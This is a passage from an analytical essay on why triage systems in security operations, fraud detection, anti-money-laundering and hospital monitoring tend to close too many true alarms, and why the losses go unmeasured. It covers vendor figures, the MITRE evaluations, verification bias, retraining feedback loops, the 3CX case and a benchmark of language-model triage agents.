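In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 73% of security teams named false positives as their biggest detection problem. Munshaw reports this figure in *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering*, an article on the website of the security company Sophos. But teams can only report the problems they notice, and analysts can't count the attacks they missed the way they can count useless alerts.

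When a security team does learn of an attack it missed, it often learns late and from someone else. Target heard of its breach from the Department of Justice, and the Illinois centre heard of two attacks from account holders.

Still, one discovered miss can matter more than years of false alarms. A head of security may fear a penalty like Capita's far more than a thousand complaints about the queue. That fear discourages closing alerts but is little help in setting a threshold. Raising the threshold shortens the queue right away, while any resulting breach may not be discovered until months later and may have several other causes.

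In other settings, misses are much easier to see. If a patient collapses and no alarm sounds, staff usually find out during the same shift. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster phones the bank. So the first step of the argument holds best for intruders and money launderers, who try to stay hidden and often leave no victim who knows to complain.

### The numbers suppliers publish

Rapid7 sells security software and also monitors customers' networks, a service called managed detection and response. It advertises its AI triage with the figure 99.93%, but describes that figure in several ways. Rapid7 (2025) called it "accuracy". Another 2025 Rapid7 post, *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy*, uses "benign alert accuracy" in its heading and "benign alert closure rate" in its text. In a press release, Rapid7 says that the system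 "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy".

These could be three different measures. The table applies each to the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, 10 of them true.

| What 99.93% might mean | True alarms lost, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that were correct | Anywhere from 0 to 7 |
| Share of closed alerts that were benign, if the stage closes about 9,000 | About 6 |
| Share of benign alerts that the stage closed | Anywhere from 0 to 10 |

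Rapid7's share of true alerts is unknown, so its actual losses may be much smaller or larger. A loss rate would settle this, but the post doesn't include one.

It isn't clear what Rapid7 counts as an alert. The post applies the closure rate to more than 8 trillion alerts a week. If the remaining 0.07% went to people, they would receive 5.6 billion a week, so most of the 8 trillion are presumably raw log events. Rapid7 does say that the system documents every alert and lets people intervene, so a customer could estimate the loss rate by checking a sample of closed alerts instead of relying on the advertised figure.

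Sophos also sells managed detection and response. In *Sophos AI Agents*, Hovor says that the company's triage agent cuts alert noise by more than 60%. Some of this reduction should come without losing true alarms, because the agent removes duplicates and recognises the activity of penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. Hovor doesn't say how much of the reduction comes from these two sources, or what share of true alarms is lost.

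Sophos (2026) later published results from a year of operation across 40,000 customers. AI closed 52% of cases without human intervention, and fully automated responses took 89 seconds from when the case was created. Closing a case can mean stopping a real attack as well as dismissing an alert, so the 52% is not the share of cases the AI dismissed. It also excludes any detections that earlier filters removed from the tens of millions that arrive each day. The published results again do not include a loss rate for true alarms.

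In *Does Sophos' Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, industry analyst Montenegro (2026) praised Sophos for publishing production data and pressed it for the false positive rate of its containment actions, which he called the "real test". This is the rate at which the AI cuts off computers that have nothing wrong with them. The question is fair because customers notice at once when that happens. But he did not ask how many real attacks were among the cases the AI dismissed. His firm, Futurum, does paid work for many technology companies.

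False alarms also create work for suppliers. Cybereason, another security company, notes that a supplier can get many support calls when detection settings produce too many false alarms.

In-house teams have measures with a similar bias, such as Capita's response-time target. Closing half of the alerts automatically would have made the target easier to meet, and wrongly closed alerts wouldn't have counted against the SOC. The same bias can get into an AI triage model through the rewards used to train it.

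### Tests with staged attacks

Public product tests are the main exception. The tester stages the attacks and knows what happened, so a miss is as visible as a false alarm. For years, the best-known of these tests even encouraged suppliers to raise too many alerts.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, imitates the methods of known hacking groups and records which steps each security product detects. It publishes the results without ranking the products. When the results recorded detections but not excess alerts, suppliers could look better by making their products more sensitive. According to *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, an article from the market research firm Forrester, some suppliers' products had issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario.

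In 2024 MITRE added harmless background activity to its product evaluations, began tracking false positives, and published the number of alerts each product raised. MITRE (2024) said it wanted the results to reflect real-world performance more accurately. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* describes 20 harmless actions that should not have triggered alerts. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told the news site CyberScoop that some products had 100% detection and a false-positive rate of 90%, according to MITRE.

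The number of alerts varied widely between products. One product raised more than a million alerts in three scenarios, according to Forrester's *Go Beyond the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation to the True Cost*. One product raised over 5,000 alerts marked high or critical, while others raised fewer than 10.

Suppliers quickly began to advertise low alert counts. *2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation results*, from ThreatDown, compares the 504 alerts from ThreatDown's product with an average of more than 60,520 across the 19 suppliers. But the product with over a million alerts alone accounts for at least 52,600 of that average, so the average is a poor guide to a typical competitor's count.

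MITRE (2025) went further, rebalancing its detection test towards "high-fidelity alerts" to help reduce alert fatigue. It also included a test of only harmless activity, in which products from three of the 11 suppliers wrongly blocked something, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. MITRE dropped another test because it was too hard to tell legitimate administration from an attack, even though MITRE had staged the attack itself.

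CrowdStrike (2025) announced its results as "100% Detection, 100% Protection, and Zero False Positives". A supplier can't earn this headline by closing every alert, because missed attacks count too. AV-Comparatives and SE Labs also test for both errors. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) combines a 14-stage attack with ordinary administrative work to see whether products raise too many alerts. It lists the nine products that passed but not those that failed. In SE Labs' July 2026 test, *Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026), no product raised a false positive, but a couple missed one or two targeted attacks each, so the remaining differences in that test were in missed attacks.

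But a good score doesn't show how many true alarms a pruning stage will lose after a year in use. Forrester notes that MITRE's evaluations last several days per supplier, including a day for changing settings and retesting, and don't reproduce the tuning that products undergo over time. Much of the pruning happens during that tuning, as the system learns what is normal for a customer and analysts add exceptions.

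Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that participation in MITRE's enterprise evaluation fell from 30 suppliers in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that MITRE might have made the test too hard. Some large suppliers, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, have joined a new SE Labs programme that follows attacks from start to finish, with results due in January 2027.

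### What a buyer can learn in a month

Many buyers also try a product on their own network before they commit. The Illinois records give a rough idea of what a 30-day trial would show. Seven successful attacks raised network alerts there between 2018 and 2022. If such attacks arrive at random at that rate, the trial has about a 13% chance of containing one. At the centre's later volume, about 720,000 alerts would arrive in the same period. The buyer would quickly see how much shorter the queue was, but the trial would probably contain no successful attack to test whether the product misses them.

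Even if the trial included one attack, the result would prove little, because a product that misses 30% of attacks would still have a 70% chance of catching it.

Buyers can improve their chances of seeing how a product handles an attack by paying someone to attack them, as the Illinois centre did. But triage products like Sophos's are designed to recognise penetration testing and treat it as benign. If the product closes the alerts from a staged attack, the buyer has to work out whether it missed an attack or correctly identified a test.

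### Exclusions that stay

Third, closing more alerts is the easiest way to look good. The best evidence is Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's August 2026 study of exclusions, which are exceptions written into detection rules. For example, antivirus upgrades kept setting off the Windows rule from the first section, so the maintainer wrote a filter for machine accounts and changed the rule's condition from "selection" to "selection and not filter".

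The exclusion took only a few lines, and the maintainer's other choices were all worse. He couldn't stop other people's antivirus programs from upgrading. A more precise rule would have taken time to write and test, and sometimes the log contains nothing that separates the harmless case from the harmful one. Lowering the alert's severity would have left just as many alerts, and deleting the rule would have removed its protection.

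The study covers nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules contributed by security staff from many organisations. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program that compared successive versions of each rule across 8,234 revisions. It counted an exclusion as added when a revision expanded what the rule ignores without expanding what it looks for. By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1.

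Exclusions accumulated across many rules, not just a few badly written ones. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 ended with fewer. Maintainers also kept adding exclusions to old rules, and the median rule was 492 days old when it received one. The share of revisions that added exclusions rose from 3.3% in the first half of the period to 7.9% in the second.

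Maintainers' notes suggest that they often added exclusions to reduce noise. Terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 31% of the notes for revisions that added an exclusion, compared with 3% for revisions that neither added nor removed one.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimated that about 90% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. They used a standard method from medical research that also takes into account exclusions that hadn't yet been removed. Maintainers made 76% of their removals within the first year.

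Exclusions probably stay in place because nobody has the job of removing them. When a rule becomes noisy, someone adds an exclusion to solve that day's problem. Removing it later means finding out what it was for, whether the harmless program still runs, and whether anything else now depends on the exception. Analysts also tend to review a rule when it fires, and the exclusion stops it from firing in the circumstances that would prompt a second look.

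One rule had accumulated 27 exclusions. Of these, 24 remained, and the other three had only been replaced by different spellings of the same exclusions. One exclusion came with a written request that each organisation replace it with its own narrower list, and the public version has not changed in three and a half years.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers revisited exclusions sooner when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique. On rules that were the only coverage, 63 of 71 exclusions were still in force (89%), compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on the others (86%). A gap this size could easily arise by chance, but maintainers removed only eight exclusions in the smaller group, too few to rule out a modest difference. The comparison also covers only how long exclusions lasted, not whether maintainers thought harder before adding one to such a rule,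 as they may have.

Another limit is that the program made mistakes. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed 83% of the additions he could judge, but he left more than a fifth of the sample undecided. More importantly, SigmaHQ is a public collection, not a working SOC. Organisations that use its rules inherit the exclusions, but they may edit them or have other tools that cover the same attacks.

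We also can't tell from the study which exclusions were wrong. Antivirus programs still upgrade themselves, and an exclusion that was right in 2022 may well be right today. Three-year survival of 86.7% could mean that nobody reviewed old exclusions or that most of them were sensible. The study shows that exclusions build up, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they have hidden.

Combining related alerts into one case can shorten a queue without closing alerts or discarding evidence. In MITRE's 2025 evaluation, products from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts per scenario, while others raised hundreds. According to Forrester, the products with fewer alerts weren't necessarily detecting less, because suppliers increasingly combine related alerts. But a supplier has to build this into the product, whereas any analyst can quickly add an exclusion to a noisy rule.

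### Sensitive monitors

The fourth step, that little counteracts the pressure to cut false alarms, is the weakest. Hospital monitors are an exception. Ruskin and Bliss (2019), in *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety*, write that manufacturers set default alarm limits to be very sensitive so that true events aren't missed. As a result, most alarms are unreliable and staff often ignore them. They cite a study that recorded 8,975 alarms during 25 procedures, about 1.2 a minute.

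People often attribute this to fear of lawsuits, which is plausible, although Ruskin and Bliss don't mention liability. When a patient dies, the family can blame the manufacturer if the monitor stayed silent, but the hospital is more likely to be blamed if the monitor sounded and nobody came. Hospital staff, rather than the manufacturer, also have to listen to the alarms.

Hospitals have different incentives from monitor manufacturers. Ruskin and Bliss report that the US Food and Drug Administration counted more than 500 alarm-related deaths in five years, and that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made alarm management a national safety goal. Ruskin and Bliss advise clinicians to fit alarm limits to each patient and disable alarms that aren't essential. So a cautious manufacturer determines how many alarms a new monitor raises, and the ward then has good reason to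 reduce them.

### Banks that cry wolf

Banks face a more explicit penalty. US regulators can fine a bank for failing to report suspicious activity, but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) analyzes the consequences using the first formal economic model of money-laundering enforcement.

In the model, a bank checks a transaction and gets either a high or a low signal of laundering. Write α for the share of transactions that are laundering, and δ for the chance that the signal is right. If the signal is low, the chance that the transaction is laundering anyway is:

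$\beta_0 = \dfrac{\alpha(1-\delta)}{\alpha(1-\delta) + (1-\alpha)\delta}$

Filing a report costs the bank c. If it doesn't file, it pays a fine F only if the transaction really was laundering and the government uncovers it without a report, which happens with probability I₀. The expected fine is therefore β₀I₀F, and the bank will report even transactions that look innocent once that exceeds the cost of filing:

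$F > \dfrac{c}{\beta_0 I_0}$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of transactions are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs $100, and the government would uncover 5% of unreported laundering. After a low signal, the chance of laundering is about 0.11%, so a fine above roughly $1.8 million makes it worthwhile for the bank to report every transaction. The reports then contain no information, because the government can't tell which transactions the bank found suspicious. If the fine is below about $24,000, the bank wouldn't report even the transactions with a high signal, and this would be true even if checking were free.

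Takáts predicts that as fines increase, prosecutions will first rise and then fall. He also concludes that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm, because greater harm justifies more government investigation, which makes a fine of any given size more likely and so more frightening to banks. His proposed remedies include lower fines, a guaranteed period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report.

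He found some support in American data. Fines by FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports whether or not the activity was suspicious. A few years of national totals can't show that fines caused the decline in prosecutions, but the complaint describes the behaviour the model predicts.

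Better data from Italy suggest a less gloomy conclusion. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential records to compare how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones, so some of the extra reports may have been true alarms that banks would otherwise have kept to themselves. In 2022, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still described the crying-wolf effect as a crucial shortcoming that any anti-laundering system must address. Both sides agree that enforcement makes banks report more, but they disagree about how useful the additional reports are.

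But this pressure acts most directly on the decision to file a report, which comes at the end of the process. Reviewing alerts takes staff time, and a bank can save that time by limiting how many alerts reach an investigator, as U.S. Bank did when it capped alerts to suit its staffing. A bank can therefore examine too few cases and still file too readily on the ones it does examine.

### Fraud that the bank has to pay for

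Reimbursement rules make the firms that triage fraud alerts bear much more of the cost of the fraud they miss. Since October 2024, British rules have required payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide whether to stop a £2,000 transfer for a check. The check costs £10 in staff time and annoyance. If the transfer is a scam and the bank lets it through, the bank's share of the refund is £1,000, so the check pays for itself whenever the chance of fraud is above 1%. If the victim had to bear the whole loss, the check would save the bank nothing directly, however likely the fraud was.

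The bank also learns from the claims what it missed. A victim who wants the money back has to come forward, usually long before a laundering case would reach court. The bank can then check whether its system flagged the transfer and closed the alert.

### Where the pressure is strong, weak or reversed

Takáts's formula suggests a way to compare these settings. The burden of each false alarm pushes whoever sets the threshold to cut alarms, while the chance that a miss will come to light, multiplied by the harm it would then do them, restrains them.

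By this standard, the pressure to close too many alerts is strongest in security operations. Successful attacks are rare and may stay hidden, while every alert takes up paid time. A company that monitors other organisations' networks has a particular incentive to close alerts, because it pays the analysts while the customer suffers most of the damage from a breach. Staged tests and the fear of a public disaster counteract this pressure, but the tests mostly examine a new product over a few days, and a disaster may never happen or may have another explanation.

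The pressure to cut false alarms is weaker where firms must reimburse victims of payment fraud, because they pay for the fraud they miss. Manufacturers of bedside monitors and banks deciding whether to file a report face the opposite pressure, because they have more to fear from missing a real problem than from raising a false alarm.

Money-laundering alerts at banks fall somewhere in between. The possible fines are large, but unreported launderers are rarely discovered, and the bank pays for alert review every day. On a hospital ward, the people who cut back alarms are close enough to notice many of the emergencies that the remaining alarms miss, which should make them more careful than a distant SOC. But serious emergencies are rare on most wards, so a unit can go months before it learns that it has silenced too many alarms.

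## Why a wrongly closed alert leaves no record

A security team that closes 9,000 alerts a day unread may log the time, score and reason for each closure, but the log won't show which closures were mistakes. Someone has to investigate an alert to find out whether it was true, and usually nobody does once the pruning stage has closed it. A team therefore tends to judge its loss rate from the alerts it investigated, which are the ones the stage kept open.

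### Selective labels and verification bias

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, and the standard reference is *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). Its main example is bail, where the court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. Judges choose whom to release partly for reasons that aren't recorded, such as how someone behaved in court, so the released defendants aren't a random sample. A model that predicts well for released defendants could do badly on the rest.

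With alerts, outcomes are missing for the cases judged safe rather than the cases judged risky, but the difficulty is the same. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that system is supposed to improve. A SOC that wants to replace its filter has verdicts only on the alerts the old filter let through.

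Doctors encountered this problem decades earlier and call it verification bias. Patients with a positive exercise stress test usually have coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries that confirms or rules out disease, while most of those who test negative don't. Researchers may then calculate the stress test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, using only the patients who had angiography. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the result is too high because most of the ill patients the test missed aren't in the data.

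Begg and Greenes published one of the earliest corrections for verification bias in 1983, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. But *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* states that no such correction works unless at least one patient with a negative result has the definitive test. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias the researchers hadn't recognised in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, and a later review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

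The same thing happens in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, where the pruning stage closed three of the 10 true alarms. Reviewers open the 1,006 alerts that get through and confirm seven as true. Because they never see the three that were closed, their records show a loss rate of zero, when the real rate is 30%. The records would still show zero if the stage had closed nine of the 10.

A few spot checks hardly change this if the team simply adds the results to its other records. Write m for the true loss rate and s for the share of closed alerts that reviewers check at random. The loss rate calculated from the pooled records is then, on average, roughly

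$\dfrac{ms}{ms + (1 - m)}$

If the true loss rate is 30% and the team checks 1% of closed alerts, the measured loss rate is only about 0.4%. To correct this, the team has to scale up the checked alerts to represent all the closed ones, which is the idea behind Begg and Greenes's correction.

Precision doesn't have this problem. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that predictive values are unbiased if the test result alone decides who gets the definitive test. The reviewers' figure of seven true alerts in 1,006 is correct. A team can therefore use the same records to report an accurate precision and a very inaccurate loss rate, and nothing in the records would show that the loss rate is wrong.

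Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and work out which of them the model would also have detained. They can then compare the result with those of stricter judges. Something similar might work for a SOC where some analysts escalate far more alerts than others. It doesn't work with a single model that applies one threshold to every alert, because no other decision-maker escalates more alerts and so provides the missing outcomes.

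### What happens when the model retrains

Many pruning models retrain on an organisation's own past alerts, so what they learn depends heavily on how it stored the alerts that nobody read.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) studies insurance, where a company can establish fraud with high certainty only by investigating the claim. Insurers commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk and never those with the lowest. According to the paper, this can make learning inconsistent, meaning that the estimates don't settle on the right answer however much data arrives.

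Suppose one in five claims of a new kind is fraudulent. There is a 33% chance that the first five the insurer investigates are all honest. If the model then gives this kind of claim a low score, the insurer stops investigating it and never finds out whether the sixth claim is fraudulent, though that result might have corrected the model.

Leaving closed alerts out of the training data creates gaps but adds no false labels. Storing them as benign is worse because it mislabels any true alarms among them, and this can easily happen if the database uses one status for both "closed" and "harmless".

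Suppose 100 alerts of one type arrive each month, and all of them are true. A cap on the queue closes 30 unread and files them as benign, and reviewers correctly confirm the other 70. The next model trains on that month's records and learns that 70% of these alerts are attacks. After the cap has removed its 30, each new model closes a share of the rest equal to the benign share it has learned.

| Month | Closed by the cap | Closed by the model | Confirmed by reviewers | Attack share the next model learns |
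|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70% |
| 2 | 30 | 21 | 49 | 49% |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | 34 | 34% |

By the third month the team is losing 66 of 100 true alarms, although the attackers haven't changed their methods and the reviewers have made no mistakes. The loss rate in the team's records is zero throughout. If the team had left out the unread alerts, the model would have trained on 70 alerts, all of them attacks, and losses would have stayed at the 30 caused by the cap.

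How bad this gets depends on the closing rule. Suppose instead that the model closed a type of alert only when the learned attack share fell below 50%. It would pass on every alert the cap left, and losses would again stay at 30. With the cut-off at 75%, it would close all the alerts in the second month, file them as benign and never pass one on again. A feedback loop can therefore produce a steady error, a growing one or a sudden and permanent blind spot, and the outcome may depend on a setting that was chosen without considering this effect.

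There is little evidence that such loops occur in working systems, but two examples make them plausible. The WithSecure product described earlier automatically closes a detection that matches a previous false positive, so one mistaken verdict could lead it to close later true alarms. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts' feedback being used in later filtering and in tuning the detectors. Neither example includes a measurement of how often a loop arises.

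The best demonstration is an experiment in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), which simulated a fraud detector that retrains on its own past decisions. Nobody in that setting can verify the cases the detector flags as fraud, so honest people it flags enter the next training set as fraudsters. This is the opposite of the error made when an alert is wrongly closed. Rates of wrongful flagging differed only slightly between groups at first, and the unfairness grew as the labels became noisier. The researchers designed the experiment to mimic real fraud systems but didn't observe one.

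Some evidence also suggests that a little contamination does little harm. In *APHRODITE*, Bolzoni and Etalle described an early alert filter from 2006 that learned what a server's normal replies looked like and dropped an attack alert if the reply seemed normal. They warned that attacks in the training data might teach the filter to accept the replies that attacks produce, but they got good results on a private data set that nobody had cleaned by hand. However, they trained the filter only once, and a loop can add more contamination in every round of training.

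Nobody seems to have published a measurement of a working triage model that lost more true alarms each time it retrained. I don't find this very reassuring, because measuring that loss requires verdicts on closed alerts.

 

### What a reviewer's decision proves

Unlike the reviewers in the illustration, real reviewers make mistakes, and many triage models learn from their decisions. *REFINE* (2026), a triage system for company SOCs, trains on analysts' choices to escalate or dismiss alerts. The paper acknowledges that these labels reflect the organisation's priorities and tolerance for risk, and that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently. Training on such labels is reasonable for risks a company has decided to accept, such as an outdated Java installation, but it doesn't help with an intrusion that every analyst mistakes for routine maintenance.

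A model that copies reviewers also copies these mistakes, which improves its test results. Suppose analysts wrongly dismiss 20 of every 100 true alarms. A model that always agrees with them scores 100% but misses those 20 alarms. A better model that escalates all 100 is marked wrong on 20, because the test counts each attack the analysts missed as a false positive. A company that chose between the two based on agreement with its analysts would buy the worse one.

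Agreement among reviewers is stronger evidence than one person's decision, but they can still all be wrong. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same choice. It recommends learning from that consistency only with reason to believe it comes from expertise. If twenty analysts all close the same alert, they may know that backup software triggers it, or they may have learned the same bad habit from whoever trained them.

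Hospital records have the same problem. A doctor may override a drug-interaction warning because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, because the doctor plans to monitor the patient's blood, or because it is the twentieth warning that morning. In the second case, the warning was true but the override was still right. If the software records only the override, all three cases look the same, and Ancker and colleagues could not separate the mistaken overrides from the sound ones in their New York data.

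More triage records won't separate wrongly closed alerts from correctly closed ones. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label bias as fundamentally unobservable from observational data alone, and says that detecting it may take a dedicated experiment. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks anyone who publishes a health dataset to highlight labels that individuals assigned at their own discretion, because these carry a high risk of bias. An analyst's decision to close an alert is also a discretionary label.

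### The 3CX alerts

In one week of March 2023, many people had to judge the same true alarm, and a large share of them apparently got it wrong. 3CX makes office phone software that more than 600,000 companies use, according to ReversingLabs' *Red flags flew over software supply chain-compromised 3CX update*. Attackers whom CrowdStrike linked to North Korea put malicious code in an update to the desktop app, and 3CX signed and distributed the update as its own. The code collected browser data, and in a few cases the attackers then operated inside the customer's network by hand.

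SentinelOne (2023), whose security product was one of those that caught the attack, reports a spike in detections of the app from 22 March. Its product reacted to the app's behaviour and quarantined the installers by default. Customers began complaining on 3CX's forum at about the same time, and a government advisory, NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, cites a thread there about SentinelOne's threat alerts. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the forum's moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne and told customers to contact SentinelOne about the alerts.

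3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later said that the company had checked the update with VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many antivirus engines at once. None of them flagged it, so 3CX assumed that SentinelOne's finding was a false positive, according to ReversingLabs. SC Media's *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps* reports that Galea also said 3CX hadn't acted on the first warning immediately because it received so many warnings.

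The clean scan was weaker evidence than it seemed. The attackers had hidden their code in a library file that still carried a valid Microsoft signature, which makes antivirus software more likely to accept a file. SentinelOne's alert was based on what the program did when it ran, and 3CX overruled it using a scan that this attack could evade.

CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 March, and the next day Galea told customers to uninstall the app. 3CX's incident statement begins with a third party's report on 29 March and omits the earlier warnings, so Galea's interviews are more informative about them.

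It is less clear how many customers dismissed the alerts, or why, because the two available accounts give no count and differ slightly on the reason. ReversingLabs says that many organisations and the outside firms that manage security for them judged the warnings to be false positives and put the app on their lists of permitted software. Huntress' *Contextualizing Events & Enabling Defense* reports, from a preliminary review, that security products had quarantined the app with little explanation and that organisations permitted it because they needed their phones. Some of them may have done so even though they thought the alert could be right.

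Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recalls a customer who complained that the company's product had "demolished my call center", and says that even the company's own researchers needed almost a day to work out what the product had detected. The article promotes that product, and it gives no names or numbers to support its remark that customers who overrode the block "learned painful lessons".

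For about a week, some organisations had records in which people had examined a true alarm and judged it false. A model retrained on those records on 28 March would have learned to close the next such alarm. The attack had reached customers of several large security companies at once, so CrowdStrike's disclosure gave everyone a reason to go back and correct the verdict. An attack on a single company would be much less likely to prompt such a review.

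### Do misses come to light anyway?

A wrongly closed alert can still come to light later, when a missed intruder causes a breach, a defrauded customer complains, or a patient whose alarm didn't sound gets visibly worse. If most misses came to light this way, a team could wait and count them. How well that works varies a great deal, and the table gives a rough comparison.

| Setting | What usually reveals a miss | How soon | What tends to stay hidden |
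|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Ransom demand or a warning from outside | Days to months | Spying and quiet theft |
| Payment fraud | Customer's complaint | Days or weeks | Charges that nobody notices |
| Insurance fraud | An investigation | Often never | Most claims that nobody investigates |
| Money laundering | A criminal case | Late or never | Most of it |
| Bedside monitoring | The patient's condition | Minutes to hours | Episodes that pass without obvious harm |

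The objection is strongest for payments. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that a company learns the outcome of a transaction it approves but gets no feedback on one it blocks. A bank therefore hears about much of the fraud it missed and has more trouble finding out which honest customers it stopped. As with British reimbursement claims, the bank can also trace a disputed payment to a closed alert. The bank's count of missed fraud is still late and incomplete. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that reports may arrive several days later and that some customers rarely check their card statements.

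In network security, an analyst can discover a wrongly closed alert by investigating another alert from the same attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model's triage in a simulation with planted attacks. Across its runs, the model closed 21 to 31 of 59 alerts that showed an attack, and it left 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks with no open alert. Each of the other detected attacks still had at least one open alert that could have led an analyst to any closed ones. The researchers could count the attacks with no open alert only because they had planted them.

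When a breach surfaces, it can be hard to connect to a closed alert. ReversingLabs cites evidence that the attackers had access to 3CX's systems as early as November 2022, four months before the disclosure, and an investigator can trace a closure that old only if someone kept the logs. An AI model that closes an alert can leave an entry to find later, but an exclusion written into a detection rule, like wider limits on a bedside monitor, stops the alert from being created. An investigator then has to work out which rule would have fired.

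Hospitals learn of emergencies quickly, but they can't always tell whether an earlier alarm would have helped, because the patient was already ill. Waiting for harm to appear also misses the patients who recover by luck, but medical researchers have sometimes had to rely on it. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, and only 57 of them had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers judged the scans by whether any sign of an embolism appeared later. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses this as an example of verification bias, since a clot that dissolved unnoticed would count as a correct negative scan.

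The missed attacks that a team discovers give only a minimum for the number it lost, and they aren't typical of the rest. If one miss in five comes to light, a team that knows of two has probably lost about 10, but it can't work out the one-in-five rate from those two. Ransomware victims always find out, while a company whose designs someone quietly copied may not. A team that corrects its model using only the misses it knows about will get better at catching ransomware but may get no better at catching quiet theft.

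## True alarms lost in security operations

Security researchers have counted wrongly closed alerts by planting attacks themselves and by asking people to judge a sample of the alerts that a system would have closed. The loss rates they found range from under 1% to over 90%, so an average would be meaningless, but a buyer could ask about the causes of most of the differences.

### One model, five designs

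Many newer triage systems use a language model as an agent, which can run searches and read the results before it decides. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests five common ways of organising such an agent. Its test, ALERT-BENCH, uses logs from a simulated company network that the Austrian Institute of Technology built and then attacked. The researchers replayed four days of these logs through Wazuh, a system that collects logs and raises alerts, and kept 1,247 of the alerts. The institute had marked which log events belonged to the attack, so the researchers knew that 225 of the alerts were true.

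Each agent started with one alert, could search the surrounding logs as an analyst would, and then had to close the alert or escalate it to a person. All five agent designs used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts lost, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
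| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Asks and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest design did best and used the fewest tokens (word fragments), about 5,000 per alert compared with 33,000 for the worst. Self-Consistency lost more than half of the true alerts, but a manager who looked only at the length of the queue would have picked it because it sent analysts just 8.5% of all alerts.

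Direct-Prompt escalated 134 attack alerts and one harmless alert, as a system with a very strict threshold would. Agents like this give a verdict without a score, so they have no threshold to adjust, but their developers can change how much evidence they need before closing an alert. AIDA, a redesign by the same researchers, makes this change among others. It lost 3.1% of the same attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones.

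All 225 true alarms come from one attack campaign, and 220 of them come from two rules that fire when a web server rejects a request. The attacker set these off by scanning the server for hidden pages and weaknesses in WordPress. Many SOCs would call these failed attempts, and an analyst could do little about any one of them. Even the worst design escalated 67 alerts from the campaign, so none of the five missed the incident completely. The most serious step in the sample, when the attacker gained extra privileges on a machine, accounts for only two alerts, too few to show how well any design handles such alerts.

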